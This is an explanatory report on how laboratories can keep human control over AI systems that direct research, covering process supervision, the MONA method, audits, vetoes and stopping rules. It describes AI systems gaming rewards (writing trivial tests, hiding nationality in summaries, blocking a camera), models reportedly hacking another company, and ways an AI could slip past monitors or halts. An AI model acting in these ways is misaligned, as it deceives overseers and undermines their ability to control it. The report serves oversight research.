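Process supervision rewards a system for steps or plans that people approve of, rather than for final results. It therefore changes what the system learns to propose, whereas a funding rule changes which proposals go ahead. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argue for process supervision in an essay for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit.

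They point out that people often trust work before they see its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. To supervise an AI system by how it works, developers divide a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, then train the system on human examples of those tasks or on feedback about them. For example, they might divide a literature review into a search for papers, a set of questions about each study and a summary of the studies that pass.

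Ought gives two main reasons to prefer this approach. Developers can use it for tasks such as long-range forecasting, policy and alignment research, where results come too late or never. It also gives a capable system less opportunity to game its final score, because developers don't have to rely on that score if they know what each part of the system is for and why it should work.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also describe a compromise for business decisions. A system learns to propose actions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, then uses predicted long-term results to choose among those that look about equally good. The laboratory could do the same by having experts mark the acceptable directions and letting an outcome-trained system rank them. This is close to the rule that produced 3.25 successes in the example, so the laboratory would still reject good directions that lack an explanation.

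Critics of process supervision expect requiring a justification to reduce performance much more when systems are very capable, partly because reviewers may lack context. Suppose an AI system designing an airplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it treats its steel at. A reviewer can see that the question is reasonable, but many other questions would look just as reasonable. To recognize that this one advances the design, she may need almost as much information about the project as the system has. If her approval is the system's only reward, the reward won't favor the useful question over the others.

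Requiring a justification hinders exploratory steps most, because the value of information is hard to explain before anyone has it. The system also can't learn to take good actions for reasons its supervisors don't understand. A reward for approval, like any reward for convincing reasons, could teach it to mislead reviewers.

Reviewers can reduce these problems by spending longer on each decision or getting help from other AI systems, though both add to the cost. Process-based systems also face competition from systems trained on results. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that in image recognition and language processing, systems trained end to end on results replaced more structured ones. A reader of their essay replied that the people running a process-based system would face strong pressure to optimize it for results too.

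### Rewarding plans before their results arrive

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a form of process supervision into a specific training method. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it later. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, which is a forecast of how useful the action will be:

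ordinary reward for a step = reward now + all later rewards

MONA reward for a step = reward now + overseer's approval

Suppose an AI system doing research chooses a benchmark and then develops a method to score well on it. Overseers give two benchmarks the same approval, 0.8, without noticing that scores on one are easy to inflate. The system later scores 0.9 on that benchmark and 0.5 on the sound one. Ordinary training adds the later score to the approval, so choosing the flawed benchmark earns 1.7 and choosing the sound one earns 1.3, which teaches the system to choose the flawed one. Under MONA both choices earn 0.8, so training gives the system no reason to prefer the flawed benchmark, even though the overseers never detected the flaw.

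Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning one reward for valid tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but so simple that a bad program could pass them. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on tests it had never seen.

In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicants from its summaries alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without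 using nationality.

In the third setting, a simple grid, an agent had to push one block into a hole. An agent with a long planning horizon learned to block a camera to score twice, but the MONA agent did not. Approval with random errors could still be good enough, although larger errors required a longer horizon for good performance.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. When the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast in the loan task with the decision a frozen model made after reading the summary, the model in training went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. A laboratory using MONA could still run pilot studies to decide what to fund, but rewarding the system for the pilots' results would bring back some of the incentive to game them.

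Overseers can forecast how useful a proposed step will be in several ways. They could ask how well they would do if they carried on from the step themselves, which is very safe but limits the system to plans they could complete. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better to ask how useful the step would be if the system carried on. Overseers could also commission a research team or open a prediction market, but then they would have to trust the forecasters to have noticed any unwanted behavior.

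MONA does not prevent a single proposal from looking better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than overseers can evaluate accurately, but a research direction that lasts for years may be far too large. They also acknowledge that MONA would make it difficult or impossible for a system to learn anything like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and top players at first took for a blunder. A system trained this way could still exceed human performance, because people can recognize some good plans that they could not have devised.

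The experiments show little about how much is lost by requiring a justification, because each setting contained a known way to cheat rather than a brilliant strategy that overseers would fail to recognize. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of that time, because those systems could do only limited harm.

A theoretical result weakens another argument for process supervision, that systems learn too little from final results alone. When a 20-step project fails, it may be unclear which step was to blame. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from feedback on each step. The extra data needed grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, for example as the square or cube, rather than exponentially.

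The amount of extra data needed could still be large. If it grew with the square of the number of steps, a 20-step project might need 400 times as many examples. The proof also assumes that the data cover the situations and choices that matter, but an archive of past directions does not cover them. The proof concerns how much data a system needs to learn the reward, so it does not address whether the reward itself is wrong.

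### Milder rules

The laboratory has options between requiring reasons for every direction and requiring none. It could give each unexplained direction a small trial, require reasons only for directions that cost more than a set amount, or have the system record a prediction in advance.

The table compares these options for the ten directions. Each trial costs a tenth as much as a full direction. A direction that would succeed passes its trial 80% of the time, and one that would fail passes 30% of the time. The laboratory funds the directions that pass and spends what is left on acceptable substitutes. Under the threshold rule, three of the five unexplained directions are cheap enough to be exempt, though for simplicity each still takes one of the ten places.

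| Rule | Expected successes if unexplained directions succeed 40% of the time | Expected successes if they succeed 20% of the time and accepted ones 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons required | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Reasons always required | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Two unexplained picks allowed | 3.55 | 4.15 |
| Reasons required only above a cost threshold | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Small trial for each unexplained direction | about 4.1 | about 4.4 |

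Small trials do best in both columns, so overseers can use them without knowing how good the unexplained directions are. This advantage depends on the trials being informative. If half the directions pass regardless of merit, the totals fall to 3.5 and 4.0. A direction that shows nothing useful for three years is therefore a poor candidate for a trial, and the laboratory might prefer to allow a few unexplained picks.

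If a laboratory requires justifications only for research directions that use more than a set amount of compute, reviewers have more time for the largest ones. But an AI system could split a large direction into several small ones that each fall below the threshold, so the laboratory should count the total compute used on related work. It should also require justifications for small directions that could do serious harm.

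A laboratory that requires registered predictions gives up almost nothing, because it can still fund all ten directions and ask only for a statement of what should happen and when. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system with this requirement built in. The system studies how simulated four-legged robots learn to navigate. For each experiment, it records its prediction and later the outcome on a card with a fixed format. Nobody can edit the card afterwards, so the system can't change its hypothesis to fit the result.

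The system can also consult a network of preferences that records its user's research taste. Zhang and colleagues ran it with and without this record across 11 lines of research. Both versions refuted about three quarters of their own hypotheses, and neither drifted into only trying to raise a score. The version without the record produced the best robot controller. Because both versions used the cards, the comparison cannot show how much the cards helped. The workshop version of *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* also credits the system with finding an overlooked bottleneck and reviving an approach that the project had abandoned.

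A prediction gives overseers a reason to continue or stop a research direction, even though it doesn't explain why the direction should work. It has to be specific enough that it could turn out wrong. "Training on reversed paragraphs will improve the model" is too vague, since almost any change improves something. The system could predict that the model will make 3% fewer errors on a named test within six weeks, and the laboratory could agree in advance to stop the work if the prediction is wrong.

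## Where people can steer an automated research agenda

A laboratory can agree to stop a direction if its prediction fails, and it can keep that agreement without knowing why the system chose the direction. Stopping work is one of seven kinds of decision in an automated research agenda:

1. what the research is for;
2. what the outcome reward counts;
3. how much of the budget each purpose gets;
4. which directions the system pursues;
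5. which experiments it runs;
6. when work stops;
7. what the laboratory releases or uses.

Overseers need to understand different things for each decision, so they may still be able to control the other six even if the choice of direction is unexplained.

### Purpose, reward and budget

People can decide what the research is for without understanding the system, as long as they understand their own aims. The laboratory can tell its AI researcher to look for cheaper training methods and better honesty tests, even if nobody can explain any of the system's choices. But it could gradually lose control of this decision. If the system keeps finding good ideas for cheaper training and none for honesty tests, people may stop asking for honesty tests without ever deciding that they matter less.

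Overseers who define the outcome reward need to know what raises it, including ways to raise it without doing the work it is meant to measure. Even if they don't understand the system's choices, they can change the reward or compare it with measures the system has never seen. Anthropic points out that in the weak-to-strong study, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents designed every experiment.

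People may not keep that role. Bowkis and colleagues describe a later stage of automation in which agents invent both new lines of research and new metrics. The laboratory could still approve or reject each metric, but its overseers would have to judge whether a high score meant anything, which is much harder than reading the score.

A laboratory can divide its research budget without understanding each project, for example by reserving 30% of its compute for safety. But it can lose control of that division depending on how projects are classified, because a project that makes models follow instructions better could count as either safety or capability work. If the AI system classifies the projects and its reward favors capability work, the safety budget may slowly fill with capability projects.

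Anthropic's published figures show how much the measured share of safety research depends on definitions. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Within the part of that research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the company's caution that compute is an imperfect measure, since safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power. A laboratory that sets a share for safety should therefore also define what counts as safety work, and have someone other than the AI system measure it.

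### Directions and experiments

To approve a direction, overseers need to understand what the system proposes to do and decide whether they find it acceptable. They may not need to know why it should work. Without that explanation, they can still exclude a direction, add one of their own or pay for a small trial.

People can lose control of a research agenda before they see any proposals. Suppose the system considers 1,000 ideas and shows its overseers 20, from which they pick ten. The system has rejected 980 ideas, while the overseers have rejected only ten. Vetoing proposals doesn't help them recover a good idea they never saw. They could ask to see another ten drawn at random from the 980, which would also show them what the system tends to leave out.

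People can also assign directions themselves. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the team of agents given different starting directions did better than the team without them.

To measure how varied the work was, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, ensembles (combining several models) and self-training (training a model on its own predictions). They then calculated the entropy of the mix at each point:

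entropy = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. Nine agents in nine different families would give 3.17 bits. If six were working on self-training and three on ensembles, the figure would be 0.92. The agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few families, particularly self-training, while the assigned directions prevented this.

The result shows that people can steer a group of agents without making its work worse, but it comes from only one team in each setting. The assigned directions were also starting points within a single problem, much narrower than the laboratory's 100 directions. The amount of detail seems to matter too, since agents in the same project did worse when the researchers gave them specific ideas or a fixed workflow. Chen and colleagues' agents, which worked on other problems, gained nothing from human-written ideas.

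Overseers can't read every experiment in a large project. According to Mint, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. People can still limit agents' compute, data and access to outside systems, and keep complete logs.

A series of reasonable experiments can change a project's direction without anyone approving the change. Suppose the system starts a project to develop new honesty tests. It first runs an existing test for comparison, then fixes some bad questions in it, then looks for training methods that raise the score. After 40 experiments, the system is working on raising scores on the old test instead of developing new ones.

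Bowkis and colleagues point out that even tasks that look easy to check contain many judgment calls. For example, an agent that searches another model for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Overseers could compare the latest experiments once a month with the question they agreed to fund, which takes much less reading than following every step.

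### Stopping and release

Overseers can stop a project without knowing why it began, as long as they can recognize a warning sign and have the practical ability to halt the work. Laboratories have already stopped or delayed work much larger than a single research direction. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

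Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if its safety and security work was not far enough along by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Overseers who stop a research direction may similarly learn things they would not otherwise have had time to look for.

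A stopping rule can fail because the people bound by it can also rewrite it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including the charge that Anthropic's revised safety policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. A rule can also fail because the laboratory has come to depend on the project. If only the system can explain the code that a team uses every day, stopping the system would also stop the team's work.

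Overseers deciding whether to release or use a result need to understand what it could do, which may require tests. They can hold it back even if nobody knows why the system pursued it. A laboratory that reviews only its public releases can miss the more important decision of whether to use a new model internally, because the model may help choose and carry out the next round of research before any customer has seen it. Calvin also complains that a separate Anthropic compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

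After finishing a frontier model, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using it to improve future models, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every 90 days, and each model does most of the work on the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days, and a 90-day wait would double it. The real delays would be shorter, because older models could continue the work in the meantime. A wait gives overseers time to test the new model, but they would still have to work out what to look for.

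### When approval becomes a formality

People can keep the right to decide and still lose control of the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Real authority goes to whoever has the information.

In one model, a manager and a subordinate choose among projects, some of which would be disastrous. If the manager has studied the projects, she picks the one she prefers. If she hasn't, picking at random would be dangerous, so she does best to approve the subordinate's suggestion, provided his interests are close enough to hers. The subordinate then makes the choice, even though the manager has good reasons for approving it.

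In a simplified version for the laboratory, the overseers accept every recommendation they have no time to study. The share of decisions that match what they would have wanted with full information is then

E + (1 − E) × α

where E is the share of proposals they study and α is the chance that the system recommends what they would have chosen. Suppose α is 0.7 and they have time to study eight proposals. If the system makes ten, E is 0.8, and 94% of the decisions match their wishes. If it makes 100, E falls to 0.08 and the share to about 72%. They sign every approval in both cases, but with 100 proposals the system decides 92 of them.

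Faster research makes this worse. Suppose people used to spend five hours of a 100-hour project choosing its direction, and AI can now do the other 95 hours of work in five. Choosing the direction now takes half the project's time instead of a twentieth, so halving the time spent on it would finish the project 25% sooner. People will be under pressure to do that. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck. It also quotes an employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". This is a single remark, but it describes someone who has lost track of work they formally have authority over.

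In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager who interferes more gives the subordinate less reason to look for good projects. An AI system would not lose motivation in this way, but if its training included the overseers' decisions, it might learn to stop proposing the kinds of direction they usually reject. The overseers would then see the approval rate rise and might take this as a sign that the system was improving.

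The approval rate alone can't show who has real authority. Overseers who approve 98 of 100 proposals may have studied them and agreed, or may not have read them. A laboratory could test this by planting 20 seriously flawed proposals among the real ones. If the overseers approve ten of the 20, they miss about half of such flaws, though with only 20 planted proposals the true share could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%.

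### What the laboratories report about who directs research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The company rated the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI is not involved, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop.

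At level 3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic reports that none of the measured work had reached level 5, at which an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and then develop, test and deploy a solution.

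"Leads" therefore describes how much of a task Claude completes after a person has set it, so the 26% is not the share of research directions that Claude chose. The prompt could be "make this training run use less memory" or "find a better way to test honesty". Both are high-level, but the second leaves Claude to choose a line of research. The index does not distinguish between these prompts. Epoch AI has proposed a detailed list of AI research tasks that could be used to sort records of AI use into categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next".

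Anthropic's figures also describe its own product. The company built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, so the index might miss decisions made in person. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

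OpenAI made a simpler claim in *Research acceleration*, also published in September 2026. It announced an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". This is also a company's description of itself, and it is mainly a claim about formal authority, because it would still be true if people picked their priorities from a list that an AI system wrote.

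Some outside evidence supports both companies' accounts. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. It found that researchers used the company's models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. It also estimated that the models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI assistance, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

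Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He also accepted that heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR studied the speed of progress, so its findings do not show who chose the research directions.

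Researchers might not give reliable answers if their laboratory asked them who chose their research directions. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate estimates from surveys of this kind. A researcher who accepted the system's suggestion might remember it as their own idea, just as people in the face experiments defended choices they had not made. Records of who first proposed each direction, and what the alternatives were, would be more useful.

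### What laws and evaluators cover

A search found no law, company framework or evaluator arrangement that covers the choice of research directions. The closest ones deal with how capable AI systems are, how fast they improve and how securely developers handle them.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. By the time its AI reaches that threshold, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. The monitoring could expose an agent that breaks rules, but not necessarily one that follows them while pursuing a poor or harmful research direction.

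On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had come close to the same view in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

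Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It wants them to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as the share of compute that goes to safety. They could notice if that share fell from 6% to 3%, but their stated tasks do not include judging whether the company used that compute on worthwhile research directions.

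In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and a controlled pace of development. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek press report, developers would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them. The rules would also allow a model's training or use to be blocked if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

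Embedded evaluators have information but no right to decide what a laboratory studies. A regulator that could block training would have what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but would depend on developers and evaluators for the information to use it well. METR's experience suggests that evaluators can get enough access to reach their own view, though the developer could still redact most of the supporting evidence before the public saw it.

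There are good reasons not to have outsiders pick a laboratory's research directions. A government office would be slow and would have the same trouble judging them as the laboratory's own committee. A more modest rule could require developers to disclose how they divide compute between purposes, who proposed the largest research directions, and who could have stopped them.

### How much a random audit can catch

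Suppose the laboratory's system now runs many small directions instead of a few large ones. It submits 100 proposals, and five of them are unacceptable, perhaps because they would train models to hide their reasoning. The overseers have time to read ten, so they pick ten at random. The chance that all five unacceptable proposals fall outside the sample is

90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 ≈ 0.58

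so the sample includes at least one of them 42% of the time. With 30 proposals, the chance rises to 84%.

Reviewers also have to recognize the unacceptable proposals they read. If they have a 50% chance of recognizing each one, independently of the others, their chance of catching at least one falls to 23% if they read ten proposals and 56% if they read 30. For a 95% chance, they would need to read 90 of the 100 proposals, compared with 45 if they recognized every unacceptable proposal they read.

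The assumption of independence may also be too optimistic. If all five proposals share a flaw, reviewers who don't know about it will likely miss it in every one, so reading more proposals helps much less.

| Proposals reviewed at random | Sample includes an unacceptable one | Reviewers recognize at least one, independent misses | Reviewers recognize at least one, same flaw in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
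| 10 | 42% | 23% | 21% |
| 30 | 84% | 56% | 42% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% | 50% |

The last column may be more realistic for an AI system, because it can repeat the same error in many proposals. To improve on the 50%, the laboratory would need reviewers who know about different flaws, rather than more hours from the same reviewers.

A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the proposals are acceptable. Suppose the overseers start out thinking it equally likely that the batch contains five unacceptable proposals or none. If they read 30 proposals and find nothing wrong, there is still a 31% chance that the batch contains five unacceptable ones, even if their misses are independent.

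Laboratories already do something like this with the actions of their agents, although they choose the cases differently. Anthropic's automated monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the highest-priority cases to people. Business Today reports that the monitoring flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore see very roughly one case for every one to two million transcripts.

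Having people review the most worrying cases makes sense when problems are rare, because a random sample would probably miss them. If one transcript in 10,000 contained a serious problem, a random sample of 50 would include such a transcript about 0.5% of the time. But people who read only what a monitor passes on can't learn what it overlooks. Unacceptable research proposals may be much more common than dangerous actions. If 5% of a large number of proposals were unacceptable, a random sample of 50 would include at least one 92% of the time. Overseers of a research agenda should therefore read some proposals that no AI system has selected.

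### Audits, reserved budgets, vetoes and stopping rules

An audit is mainly a way for overseers to learn about the system. It doesn't remove many unacceptable proposals unless overseers respond to the findings by checking the remaining proposals. Other measures limit the damage more directly, and the same example gives a rough comparison.

Suppose every direction uses the same amount of budget, five of the system's 100 directions are unacceptable, and reviewers recognize half of the unacceptable ones they read. Under a reserved budget, people choose 30 acceptable directions and the system chooses the other 70. Under a stopping rule, the laboratory checks each direction after spending a fifth of that direction's budget and catches half of the unacceptable ones. The table counts unacceptable work in full directions, so a direction stopped at that check counts as 0.2.

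| Measure | Unacceptable work carried out | System's proposals that people read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 0 |
| Random audit of 30, rejecting those recognized | 4.25 | 30 |
| Reserved budget | 3.5 | 0 |
| Stopping rule | 3.0 | 0 |
| Veto after reading all the proposals | 2.5 | 100 |
| Veto and stopping rule | 1.5 | 100 |
| Reserved budget, veto and stopping rule | 1.05 | 70 |

A veto removes more unacceptable proposals than any other single measure here, but it takes by far the most reading and works only if reviewers recognize those proposals. If each proposal takes four hours to read, 100 take 400 hours. Reviewers in a hurry would recognize fewer unacceptable proposals. If they recognized only one in five, the veto would leave 4.0 unacceptable proposals, and the reserved budget and the stopping rule would both do better without anyone reading a proposal.

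A reserved budget works even if overseers understand none of the system's choices, because it limits how much the system can direct. It also keeps people in practice at choosing directions, a skill they will need if they ever have to take over. The number of successes lost depends on how much better the system chooses than people do. If 40% of the system's directions succeed and 25% of people's do, giving people 30 of the 100 reduces expected successes from 40 to 35.5. The assigned directions in the weak-to-strong experiment suggest that the loss could be smaller, at least when people choose the direction and agents do the rest.

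Stopping rules work best when the harm appears early and grows slowly. They can't undo a result that is dangerous as soon as it exists, such as a recipe for evading monitors, so the laboratory needs to veto such work before it starts. They also depend on a check that the system can't influence. If the system writes the progress reports, the laboratory might stop only the projects that the system describes unfavorably.

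The combined figures assume that each measure catches different proposals. If the later check misses the same flaws as the reviewers, adding the stopping rule to the veto still leaves 2.5 instead of 1.5. The laboratory could reduce that risk by basing the review and the later check on different evidence. For example, reviewers could read the proposals, while the later check tests the models the project has produced and ignores what the system has written about them.

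The random audit performs worst of the single measures, but the laboratory needs something like it to set up the others. Nobody knows at the start that five proposals in 100 are unacceptable or that reviewers miss half of them. Audits can help estimate how many proposals are unacceptable, and planted proposals can help estimate how often reviewers miss them. The laboratory can then decide how much of the budget to reserve and which directions need a full review.

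The laboratory should also test whether it can stop its system. Once or twice a year, it could pick a few healthy research directions at random and halt them for a week. If a team can't continue without the system, or an agent resumes the work under another project's budget, the laboratory will find out when nothing urgent depends on the halt.
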